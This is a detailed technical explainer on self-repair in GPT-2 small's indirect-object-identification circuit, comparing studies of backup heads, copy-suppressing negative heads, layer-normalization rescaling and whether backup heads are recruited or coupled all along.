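The 89% is an average for this kind of prompt, and recovery may vary a good deal from one sentence to the next. Gong and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.11 for the final logit difference, but this measures how much the averages of four prompt sets differ, not how much individual prompts do. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from other language models running on ordinary text and found that the amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without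 the head.

### Why one study found 5% and the other 11%

The net fall of 0.28 is 11% of 2.57, about twice the percentage that Wang and colleagues found. The studies differ in their prompts and knockout methods.

Gong and colleagues used only one template, "When A and B went to the place, B gave an object to", in which the correct name always comes first, while the 2022 study used 15. The intact model's preference is weaker on these prompts, at 2.57 instead of 3.56, so the same fall is a larger percentage. A fall of 0.28 from 3.56 would be only 8%, so the different starting points explain about half of the gap.

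The remaining difference, between a fall of 0.28 and one of 0.18, could come from the prompts or the knockout method. The 2022 study used mean ablation, which keeps each name mover's average output, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes that too. The average output should favour the two names about equally, so removing it should have little direct effect on the logit difference. But later heads and MLPs read the whole residual stream and may behave differently without that average, and Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can also strongly affect the final normalization.

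Neither paper reports the fall for the other's combination of prompts and knockout, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from each. The 11% is also inexact. When Gong and colleagues turned the same three heads down in stages in another experiment, the logit difference fell by 9% at full removal, from 2.58 to 2.36. Whether the fall is 5%, 9% or 11%, the model loses far less of the logit difference than the name movers contribute directly.

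### Removing the backup heads as well

A rise in direct contribution shows that the backup heads write more in favour of the right name, but the model's performance may not depend on that increase. Gong and colleagues tested whether it does by removing the backup heads together with the name movers and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

| Heads removed | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together | Ratio |
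|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect roughly equals the sum. The eleven heads therefore depend on one another in a way that tests on single heads do not reveal.

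The backup heads matter more once the name movers are gone. In the table, removing all eight backup heads lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are working. After the name movers are removed, removing the same eight lowers it by another 1.02 (1.30 minus 0.28), more than three times as much.

The three name movers do not show this pattern among themselves. Removing all three together does no more damage than the sum of removing each one separately. The compensation for each name mover therefore cannot depend much on the other two, and it is not exhausted when all three are missing.

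The model partly recovers even from losing the backup heads. After the name movers are removed, the backup heads directly contribute 1.68 to the logit difference, but removing them as well lowers it by only 1.02. By the same formula as before, the recovery is 0.66, or about two-fifths of their direct contribution.

In the intact model, the eleven heads together contribute 3.09 to the logit difference, which is more than its total of 2.57 because other heads reduce it. If no other component had responded to their removal, the logit difference would have fallen to −0.51, and the wrong name would have had the higher logit on average. Instead, it falls to about 1.27, and Gong and colleagues report that the model is still 71% accurate on the task. The backup heads matter a great deal once the name movers are gone, but the model can recover much of the loss without them.

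### Stopping the backup heads from responding

Removing a backup head takes away two things: the contribution it was already making in the intact model, and any change in that contribution after the knockout. Freezing takes away only the change. Gong and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Run the intact model and store the outputs of the eight backup heads at END.
2. Remove the name movers, let everything else respond and record the logit difference.
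3. Remove the name movers again, but hold the eight backup heads at their stored outputs.
4. Subtract the logit difference in step 3 from the one in step 2.

Stopping the backup heads from responding lowers the logit difference by 0.57 (standard deviation 0.09 across the four prompt sets), from 2.29 to about 1.72. The eight heads' direct contribution in the intact model also happens to be 0.57, but this is a different quantity.

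This is direct evidence that the heads' response helps to preserve the right answer. It is less clear that these eight heads are special, because freezing a random set of eight lowers the logit difference by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The drop for the documented heads is much more consistent, but some random sets may cause a drop nearly as large.

The freezing result agrees fairly well with the joint removal. Freezing the eight heads preserves the 0.57 they contribute to the logit difference in the intact model, and removing them eliminates it, so the two results should differ by about that much. Freezing leaves a logit difference of about 1.72 and removal leaves 1.27, a gap of 0.45.

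### Why 1.11 and 0.57 need not agree

The backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rises by 1.11, but preventing their response lowers the logit difference by only 0.57. The two numbers differ because other parts of the model react to the backup heads and the final rescaling changes.

Later components read what the backup heads write. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10.10 adds another 0.3 in favour of "Mary" once the name movers are gone, and negative name mover 11.10 lowers the logit difference by 0.15 in response. Freezing 10.10 prevents both changes, so the logit difference falls by only 0.15. MLPs can also amplify or weaken a backup head's effect. Direct logit attribution does not include these indirect effects in the head's contribution.

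The final rescaling can raise a head's direct contribution even if the head's output is unchanged. The knockout cannot alter the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, so freezing them has no effect, and the loss of 0.57 comes entirely from the six backup heads in layers 10 and 11. The rise of 1.11, however, includes any change that rescaling causes in the contributions of 9.0 and 9.7.

The rise of 1.11 measures how much more of the final logit difference comes directly from these heads. The freezing loss of 0.57 measures how much worse the model would do if the heads could not change their outputs but everything after them could still react. The 1.02 from removing the eight heads measures how much the model relies on them in total once the name movers are gone, including what they would have contributed anyway.

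Gong and colleagues warn against treating the freezing loss as a share of the total repair, so the backup heads' loss of 0.57 does not show that they account for a quarter of the total recovery of 2.24. Freezing affects how later heads react, so the losses for different sets of heads do not add up to a fixed total. One other set of eight that Gong and colleagues tested gives a loss of 1.97. Shares are easier to justify with direct contributions, which do add up to the logit difference.

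### Removing fewer than three name movers

Much of the lost logit difference comes back even when only one name mover is removed. In the TransformerLens replication, head 9.9 directly contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.63. The recovery is therefore 2.36, or 79%.

Backup head 10.10 changes the most of the backup heads, adding about 0.8 to the logit difference. Negative name mover 10.7 adds about 1 by lowering the correct name's logit less than before, and several smaller changes supply the rest. The replication uses only eight prompts, so its 79% is a rougher estimate than the 89% for all three heads. Still, the replication shows that one backup head can supply a third of the recovery when one name mover is missing.

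Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers cumulatively, starting with the one that had the largest effect on its own. At each stage, they measured the length of each backup head's output vector relative to its length in the intact model, and how much the logit difference fell when they removed one more head. The table gives averages for the eight backup heads and for a matched random set.

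| Name movers removed | Length of backup heads' outputs | Cost of removing one backup head | Cost of removing one random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.102 | 0.009 |

On average, backup heads become more important as each name mover is removed, and end up about twice as important as in the intact model. The random heads show no such increase.

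These averages still understate the eight heads' combined effect. With all three name movers gone, the drops in logit difference from removing each backup head separately add up to about 0.82, but removing all eight at once lowers it by 1.02. The backup heads seem to compensate for one another to some extent, so removing them one at a time underestimates each head's contribution. A larger version of the same problem hid the backup heads in the intact model.

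After the knockout, the backup heads' output vectors are only 15% longer on average, but their direct contribution to the logit difference triples. The increase must therefore come mainly from a change in the direction of these vectors. That fits the explanation that the heads shift their attention from one name to the other.

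## What else offsets the loss: negative heads and layer normalization

The eight backup heads supply only about half of the recovery. The rest comes from other attention heads, including the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of "Mary" in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, 11.10 lowered the logit difference by less than before, and 10.7 now raised it.

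A negative head can offset part of the loss by subtracting less from the logit difference. To use made-up numbers, if head 10.7 subtracts 1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 after the knockout, the logit difference gains 1.0, the same as if a backup head had started to add 1.0. In the TransformerLens replication, where only name mover 9.9 was knocked out, head 10.7 offset more of the loss than any backup head did.

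### How head 10.7 suppresses a copied word

*Copy Suppression* explains what 10.7 does with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, simply because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". On the IOI prompt, the same behaviour takes three steps:

1. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary" into the residual stream at END, so the stream now predicts "Mary".
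2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "Mary", and the head attends there.
3. The head writes against "Mary". This lowers the name's logit, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

Without the name movers, the residual stream predicts "Mary" less strongly when it reaches head 10.7. The head then attends less to "Mary" and suppresses it less. This doesn't require a mechanism for detecting that other heads are missing.

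The researchers checked the third step in the head's weights by calculating

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

where MLP₀(W_E) contains the token embeddings after the first MLP. Each column estimates how 10.7 would change every logit if it attended to one particular token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most.

To check the second step, they replaced the OV matrix with the QK matrix:

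W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

This test estimates how strongly head 10.7 attends to each token in the text when the model predicts a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was with the predicted token itself. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a head that only attended to repeats of the current word might also do well on this test. To check this, the researchers used ordinary token embeddings on the query side instead, again taken after the first MLP. The matches became much weaker, which suggests that 10.7 responds to predictions and not just to repeated words.

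Head 10.7 also suppresses copying outside the IOI task. On a large sample of web text, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Its help after the knockout is therefore probably a by-product of this general behavior. Copy suppression seems to restrain the model's confidence, since 10.7's direct effect makes the model less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so.

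### Why the penalty shrinks, and why 10.7 turns positive

To test how much the negative heads depend on the name movers, the researchers replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from three-name prompts, but only in the input to the negative heads. The average gap between the negative heads' attention to the IO name and to S1 was then 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10, so almost all of their preference for "Mary" over the first "John" comes from the name movers.

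This result explains how the penalty on "Mary" could nearly disappear, but not why 10.7 ends up raising the logit difference. A head that suppresses both names equally adds nothing to that difference, and the remaining gap of 0.08 should make 10.7's contribution slightly negative. To raise the difference, 10.7 must suppress "John" more than "Mary".

The second "John" may be the reason. The attention test compared "Mary" only with S1, but head 10.7 could also attend to S2. If it attended equally to all three name positions, it would suppress "John" about twice as strongly as "Mary". It would still have something to suppress because the 2022 knockout kept the name movers' average output, which favours names in general. Neither study tests this explanation.

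Head 11.10 comes after 10.7, so the less 10.7 suppresses a word, the more of the prediction is left for 11.10 to suppress. On ordinary text, this interaction accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss. Head 11.10 can also respond to the backup heads in layer 10, which write "Mary" more strongly after the knockout. Both effects would help explain why 11.10 still lowers the logit difference when 10.7 no longer does.

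### How much of the repair comes from the negative heads

*Copy Suppression* measures the negative heads' share of the recovery by comparing direct contributions before and after a knockout. For each later component c, the researchers recorded its contribution to the logit difference in the intact model (x_c) and after they ablated the name movers (y_c). The component's share of the self-repair is

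share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the later components. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. The other 61% belongs to all the remaining components, including the backup heads, for which the paper gives no separate figure.

The denominator is a net change. If one component's contribution falls after the knockout, its share is negative and the other shares sum to more than 100%. The 39% is therefore not necessarily 39% of all the increases.

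It is also unclear which heads the researchers ablated. The text describes ablating all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9. The plot also labels 10.0 as a head that responds, which makes sense only if 10.0 had not been ablated. If so, part of the 61% comes from a name mover, not the backup heads.

Gong and colleagues provide separate evidence that the response of 10.7 matters. They ranked heads by how much their direct contribution changed after the knockout, and 10.7 repeatedly appeared in the top eight. Freezing those eight heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by 1.62, compared with 0.57 for the documented backup heads. A frozen 10.7 would keep writing against "Mary" at full strength even after the knockout had removed most of the prediction it normally suppresses. But they froze the eight heads as a group, so their result doesn't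 isolate 10.7's share of the loss.

### Negative and backup heads respond in opposite ways

The name movers make the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less to it. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the logit difference.

The weight analysis in *Copy Suppression* also gives a median rank for each later head. For each of 141 names, the paper ranks all 141 by how strongly a name mover's copy of each one would draw the later head's attention to that name. The name's own copy has rank 1 if it would attract the most attention and rank 141 if it would attract the least. A head with no tendency either way would have a median rank of about 71.

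| Later head | Class | Median rank across the earlier name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | 1 |
| 11.10 | Negative | 1 |
| 11.2 | Backup | 141 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 138 to 139 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 136 to 138 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 114 to 134 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 86 to 128 |
| 11.9 | Backup | 39 to 116 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 112 to 140 |

The two negative heads are at one extreme, and head 11.2, the backup head that mattered most in the 2022 minimality test, is at the other. The explanation is weakest for 11.9, because one of the name movers tends to draw that head's attention towards the copied name. Name mover 10.0 responds to the two layer 9 name movers much as a backup head would, so the distinction between name movers and backup heads is less sharp than their names suggest.

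In the simplest version of this account, later heads respond to the prediction of "Mary" itself, the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding vector for "Mary". This is partly right for the negative heads. Their attention to "Mary" rose when the researchers added scaled copies of 9.9's output to their query input, and also when the researchers added only the part along the "Mary" vector.

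But when they broke down 10.7's preference for "Mary" over "John", the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than that part. On ordinary text, calculating 10.7's attention from the predicted token's vector alone preserved only 25% of the head's effect, and the worst failures often involved proper nouns, which IOI depends on. The 39% therefore measures what the two negative heads contribute to the repair, not how much of it this simple mechanism explains.

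The backup heads seem to depend even less on the "Mary" vector. Removing that direction from their input barely changed what most of them contributed. They must respond to something else that the name movers write, and its content is unknown.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may carry a signal that a name still needs to be moved, which the name movers normally erase after moving the name. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. This is the same as setting every head and MLP between the two groups to zero, so the test shows that the backup heads can move names when given the earlier stream. It doesn't identify the signal or show that the name movers erase it.

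### What the final rescaling adds

The logit difference can also change without any head or MLP changing its output. Before the model calculates the logits, layer normalization centres the residual stream and divides it by a scale S:

LN(x) = (x − x̄) / S

x̄ is the average of the stream's 768 numbers, and S is proportional to the length of the centred vector. Layer normalization divides every component's contribution by the same S, then applies a learned linear transformation. Removing a head that was writing in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S falls and all the remaining contributions grow.

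Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for the case where no later head or MLP responds:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

S is the scale in the intact model, S′ is the scale after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the intact scale. The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the rescaled loss of the head's direct effect. The formula also works for the difference between two logits.

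As a made-up example, take a logit difference of 3.0 to which one head directly contributes 1.0. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.05, the change is

(0.05 × 3.0) + (1.05 × −1.0) = −0.90

Without the rescaling, the logit difference would have fallen by 1.0. Rescaling therefore recovers 0.1, or a tenth of the loss.

Rescaling can do much less by itself when all three name movers are missing. If no other component responded, only about 0.06 of the logit difference would remain on the prompts that Gong and colleagues used. Even an S/S′ of 1.2 would raise this only to 0.07. Rescaling can matter more once other heads have restored part of the difference. If they brought it back to 2.0 at the old scale, an S/S′ of 1.1 would add another 0.2.

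Rescaling is also a poor explanation for the changes in the two main groups of heads. The backup heads' direct contribution roughly triples, which rescaling alone could cause only if S fell to about a third of its intact value. The other 133 heads as a group lower the logit difference in the intact model but raise it after the knockout. Rescaling can't cause this change of sign, because it divides every contribution by the same positive number.

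Zero ablation changes the length of the residual stream more than mean or resample ablation does, so Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding it or freezing layer normalization. Rescaling could therefore play a larger part in Gong and colleagues' zero-ablation results than in the 2022 mean-ablation results.

### Holding normalization fixed

GPT-2 small also normalizes the stream before every attention layer and every MLP, so removing the layer 9 name movers changes the scale of what the heads in layers 10 and 11 read. Gong and colleagues tested whether these changes create the backup effect:

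1. They ran the intact model and stored the scale at every layer normalization.
2. They repeated their ablations with all of these scales fixed at the stored values.
3. They compared each head's conditional growth with and without the fixed scales.

Conditional growth is how much the effect of removing a head increases once the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues calculate it from changes in the logits of all tokens, not only "Mary" and "John".

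| Average conditional growth | Normal run | Scales fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backup heads | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Other candidate heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

With the scale held fixed, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so most of it does not come from rescaling. The average for the other heads became clearly negative, meaning they tend to matter less once the name movers are gone. In a normal run, rescaling hides this decline.

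Fixing the scales therefore made the backup heads easier to tell apart from the rest. The ROC-AUC for ranking heads by conditional growth rose from 0.941 to 0.983. It was 0.978 when Gong and colleagues also fixed the averages that layer normalization subtracts.

The missing 19% is a share of the backup heads' conditional growth. It can't be converted into a share of the recovered logit difference of 2.24, because the score uses squared logit changes, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token.

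### Which shares can be added together

Only the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured before and after the same knockout can be read as shares of one total, because they come from the same prompts and add up to the recovery of 2.24.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% from the eight backup heads | Recovery after zero ablation of the three name movers | Gong and colleagues |
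| 52% from the other 133 heads | The same recovery | Gong and colleagues |
| −2% from everything else | The same recovery | Gong and colleagues |
| 39% from heads 10.7 and 11.10 | Net change in the direct contributions of later components | *Copy Suppression* |
| 81% kept with the scales fixed | The backup heads' own conditional growth | Gong and colleagues |
| About 30% from layer normalization | The direct effect of single heads in several models on ordinary text | Rushing and Nanda |

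The first set of shares has no separate row for layer normalization. Each contribution uses the scale from its own run, so all three figures already include the effect of rescaling. Adding Rushing and Nanda's 30% would count some of that effect twice, and their figure does not come from IOI.

The 39% can't be subtracted from the 52% either. The negative heads' share would be about 0.87 if they accounted for 39% of the recovery of 2.24, which fits within the rise of 1.17 among the other 133 heads. The two results are therefore compatible, but *Copy Suppression* may not have knocked out head 10.0, and its sum covers only later components. Measuring the share directly would require knocking out the same three name movers on one set of prompts and recording heads 10.7 and 11.10 separately from the other 131, once with the layer normalization scales free and once with them fixed.

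## Whether the backup heads switch on or respond all along

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the backup heads copy names only when the regular name movers are ablated, as the word "backup" suggests. They are more guarded in their appendix, where they note that the heads contributing most after the knockout already had slightly positive effects before it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that later heads respond to the name movers constantly, as much in the intact model as in the damaged one, and that a knockout only makes the response visible.

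### Which heads can respond

The order of the layers limits both accounts, because removing a head can change the outputs of heads in later layers only.

| Backup heads | Name movers whose loss can change their output |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 9.7 | None |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.2, 11.9 | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 |

At most six of the eight heads can therefore switch on, either directly or through an intermediate component. The layer 9 MLP reads the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9, and the layer 10 heads read that MLP's output. Heads 11.2 and 11.9 also read everything layer 10 writes, including the outputs of 10.0 and the negative name mover 10.7. Both 10.0 and 10.7 react to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, so a change in 11.2 may be caused by a change in another head.

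### Recruitment and standing coupling

Gong and colleagues favour the recruitment account, in which ablating the primary heads activates a dormant backup. Their proof that tests on the intact model can miss such a component uses a small invented model that shows dormancy in its purest form:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · a] · w

In this formula, w is a direction that supports the right answer, a is the backup's activation (equal to 1), and q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. When q is 1, the formula multiplies a by 0, so removing the backup changes nothing. When q is 0, the backup supplies all of w.

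The documented backup heads are partly active even in the intact model. Even 10.6, the example Gong and colleagues choose, puts 0.29 of its attention on the IO name there.

Ahmad and colleagues propose a standing coupling instead. They treat the name movers' signal as a quantity λ that an experimenter can turn up or down, and claim that each later head's contribution E to the right answer depends on it in a straight line:

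E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the head's contribution when the signal is neutral, and the slope γ is fixed in the trained model. Ahmad and colleagues call a head with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the name movers when they are strong and does so less as they weaken. A head with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Ahmad and colleagues developed the idea on a different task, in which four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. Of 81 small components that could respond to the main carriers of the verdict, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had chosen the task and the components themselves, so they turned to the IOI circuit, where others had already labelled the heads.

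An ordinary knockout cannot distinguish between the two accounts because it gives only two measurements, one with the name movers and one without. A straight line, a smooth curve and a sudden switch can all fit those two points.

### Varying the signal by degrees

The experiment uses 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same template with the names exchanged, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary" in the first and "John" in the second. For each pair, the researchers took these steps:

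1. Run both prompts and store the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9.
2. Run the first prompt again with the two heads' outputs set to a mixture of the stored ones, and recompute everything after them.
3. Run it once more with the same mixture, but also replace one later head's output with its output on the second prompt, where 9.6 and 9.9 carry the matching mixture.
4. Subtract the second logit difference from the first. The result is the later head's contribution E.

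The mixture for each name mover is

a(λ) = ((1 + λ)/2) · a(first prompt) + ((1 − λ)/2) · a(second prompt)

Ahmad and colleagues call λ the dose. At λ = +1, the name movers write their normal output, which favours "Mary". At λ = 0, they write the average of their outputs on the two prompts, which favours neither name. At λ = −1, they write their output from the other prompt, which favours "John".

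The contribution E is a total effect, because everything after the replaced head can respond to the change. Each line was fitted to three doses (+1, 0 and −1), and two others (+½ and −½) were held out to check the fit. Prompts from the two halves of a pair could have different values of "own" but had to share one slope.

Head 11.2 has a slope of −0.127. When the dose falls from +1 to 0, its contribution to the right answer rises by 0.127, and by the same amount again when the dose falls to −1. The paper gives no value of "own" for the IOI heads, so suppose that it is 0.05:

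| Dose λ | Name movers' signal | Contribution of 11.2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | 0.05 − 0.127 = −0.077 |
| +½ | Half strength | 0.05 − 0.063 = −0.013 |
| 0 | Neutral | 0.05 |
| −½ | Half reversed | 0.05 + 0.063 = 0.113 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | 0.05 + 0.127 = 0.177 |

The head follows one rule throughout, and its effect on the right answer changes from negative to positive at a dose of about 0.39. A researcher who saw only the first and third rows would find a negative effect in the intact model and a positive one after a knockout, so the head would seem to have switched roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this kind of reversal for head 11.2 when they ablated the name movers.

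Mean ablation fits on the same scale. Across the prompt pairs, replacing a name mover's output with its average is equivalent to a median dose of +0.03 for 9.6 and 0.00 for 9.9, so a typical mean knockout lands at the neutral point. Individual prompts can land far from it, because the dose depends on how much the head's output differs between the two prompts:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In this formula, v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the two outputs, and Δ is the second output minus the first. For example, if the output were a single number, 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, a replacement of 1.8 would give a dose of −0.2. If the outputs were 2.1 and 1.9, the same replacement would give a dose of −2, well past full reversal. Under mean ablation, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. The same knockout can therefore disturb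 the later heads by very different amounts on different sentences.

### The slopes

Ahmad and colleagues list ten heads of the circuit in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to heads 9.6 and 9.9. A head counts as following the law if its slope differs reliably from zero and a curve does not describe its response better than a straight line, meaning that the squared term is no larger than the linear one.

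| Head | Class | Slope γ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not on the 2022 list | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
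| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, all with negative slopes. None of them is a relay, unlike in the true-or-false task. For these seven, the line accounts for a median of 97% of the variation in the fitted points.

Head 10.7 has the largest slope, seven times the next largest and more than three times the combined slopes of the six backup heads in the table. Its response also has a known cause, copy suppression. The result for 10.7 is therefore the strongest evidence for the standing-coupling account, although 10.7 is not a backup head.

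Only four of the eight backup heads (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) follow the law. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 show no reliable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond. The slopes for 10.10 and 10.6 differ by 0.0055, which is less than the standard error of either slope, so the data do not establish that these two heads respond differently.

The circuit's earlier heads serve as a control because their outputs cannot change in this experiment. Their total effects can still change, since they may normally work through the name movers that the experimenter is holding fixed. No head in layer 9 or before met the test. Among the early heads whose effect did change, the median slope was about a tenth of the median for the later heads.

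### The heads most like name movers respond least

According to the 2022 descriptions, three of the testable backup heads (10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers in the intact model. These heads also have the three smallest slopes in the table, which neither paper mentions. Their slopes average 0.011 in size, compared with 0.076 for the backup heads that copy both names or prefer the subject's name (10.2, 11.2 and 11.9), though 11.9's slope is only slightly larger than 10.10's.

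A shift in attention would explain the pattern. When the name movers stop turning a head's attention away from "Mary", a head that already attends mostly to that name can improve only slightly, while one that divides its attention between the names, or attends more to "John", can go from useless or harmful to helpful. The changes in total effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured follow much the same order.

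The pattern does not hold when researchers measure direct contributions instead. Gong and colleagues report a clear rise for head 10.6, and the TransformerLens replication shows an even larger one for head 10.10. Later components may explain part of the conflict, because they can cancel some of what a head writes.

The type of intervention may also matter, since both of these results come from zero ablation. In the dose experiment, the name movers still write the average of "Mary" and "John" at λ = 0, so whatever their two outputs have in common, such as the information that a name has been copied, stays in the residual stream at every dose. A head that responds to this common part would have a slope of zero and would still react to zero ablation. The signal that Rushing and Nanda suggest the name movers erase could work this way. Nobody has measured direct and total effects under both interventions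 on the same prompts, which would show how much each difference matters.

### The route through the queries

A later head might pick up the name movers' output through its queries, keys or values. Ahmad and colleagues looked for the route in the weights alone, without running a prompt. For the query route, they calculated

score = ‖W_O W_Q W_Kᵀ‖ / (‖W_O‖ · ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖)

The name movers write to the residual stream through the matrix W_O, and W_Q and W_K produce the later head's queries and keys. The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the later head's queries read from the directions in which the name movers write.

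Ranking the ten heads by this score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by slope size (a rank correlation of 0.82, or 0.92 without head 11.10). The corresponding scores for keys and values do not match the slope ranking (correlations of −0.25 and −0.26).

The model's layout already makes the query route likely. The name movers write at END, while the keys and values for "Mary" and "John" come from earlier positions that END cannot influence, so a change at END can change how a later head attends to those names only through the query. The correlation shows that the weights also indicate which heads will respond most. The score has no sign, so it does not indicate the direction of the response. The weight analysis in *Copy Suppression* is a better guide to direction.

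### Why 11.10 does not fit

Negative name mover 11.10 is the clear exception to the law. As the dose falls, its contribution first falls and then rises, and a straight line accounts for only 41% of the variation.

Head 10.7 seems to be the cause. Weaker name movers leave head 11.10 less to suppress, but this is counteracted when 10.7 suppresses less and so leaves 11.10 more to suppress. The change in 10.7 is not exactly proportional to the dose.

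To test this explanation, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10.7 set to the same mixture as 9.6 and 9.9, so that it could no longer react by itself. The response of 11.10 became nearly straight, with the line accounting for 97% of the variation, and the slope went from −0.070 to −0.270. (The −0.070 differs from the −0.035 in the table, probably because the paper computes the reference run in two ways.) The slopes of the other heads changed much less, to between 0.73 and 1.08 times their earlier values.

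This is good evidence about 11.10, but it also shows that a slope depends on more than two heads. The slope of 11.10 nearly quadrupled between the two experiments, although its weights did not change. A slope describes everything that happens between the name movers and a later head's effect on the output, including the reactions of any other heads that are free to respond.

### How firm the line is

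The fitted lines closely predict the results at +½ and −½, the two doses that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit. Of the 40 average contributions at these doses, only two are more than two standard errors from the prediction, and both belong to head 10.7. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve through the three fitted points would probably have predicted the results almost as well. Ahmad and colleagues accept this, and say the check shows that the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is linear.

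Their larger true-or-false experiment had enough data to detect a bend. The straight line captured 65% to 91% of the variation at the half doses, depending on the model. Joining the measured points on either side cut the squared error to about a quarter of the line's, and fitting a parabola cut it to about a sixth. The line is an approximation, apparently a good one for small and moderate changes, but it fails past full reversal. On IOI, eight of the ten heads deviated from their lines by a dose of −7. The exceptions were 10.1 and 10.6, whose responses were flat.

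The results also depend on choices in the analysis. The intact run carries more than a third of the weight in the fits. Without it, two of the later heads no longer meet the test, and 8.10, an S-inhibition head that cannot respond, now does. With the other way of computing the reference run, all ten later heads meet the test, including 10.1 and 10.6. The sizes of the largest slopes are therefore more reliable than the count of seven out of ten.

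The experiment varies only two of the three name movers and leaves the third, head 10.0, free to respond. Head 10.0 has a negative slope, so it makes up part of the loss, as a backup head does. The 2022 knockout removed 10.0 too. The slopes of 11.2 and 11.9 therefore do not include their response to losing 10.0, and may underestimate how strongly those heads respond when all three name movers are removed.

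### Whether a straight line rules out backups

The contributions of the four backup heads that follow the law keep rising as λ falls from 0 to −1. This counts against one version of the recruitment account, in which a head detects that the name movers have failed and then switches on. Such a head should contribute most near λ = 0, where the name movers favour neither name, and little at λ = −1, where they work at full strength but favour the wrong name.

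The weight analysis suggests a reason. If a name mover's copy of "Mary" makes a later head attend less to "Mary", its copy of "John" should make that head attend less to "John". Reversing the signal then helps the head attend to the right name even more than neutralizing it does.

The other versions of recruitment remain possible, because a backup head can be dormant in the intact model and still respond gradually. Gong and colleagues use an invented model of a perfectly dormant backup in which q is only ever 1 or 0. If q could take values in between, the backup's contribution would be (1 − q) · a, which rises linearly from zero as q falls from 1. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, "own" would be a and the slope would be −a. The backup would have a constant coupling to the primary heads and would still contribute nothing in the intact model.

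A head's contribution at λ = +1, which is own + γ, distinguishes a dormant head from an active counterweight. A value near zero means that the head is dormant in the intact model, and a negative value means that it is already working against the right answer. The slope alone cannot distinguish them. The total effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured suggest that 11.2 is an active counterweight and 10.2 is nearly dormant.

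Gong and colleagues' own data also show a gradual response, so one can argue that the backup heads are recruited without claiming that they switch on suddenly. Besides removing the name movers one at a time, they turned all three down together in steps of a quarter. The damage from removing one backup head rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them fully removed, increasing by 0.014 or 0.015 at each step. They conclude that recruitment grows with the strength of the intervention rather than appearing only at the end.

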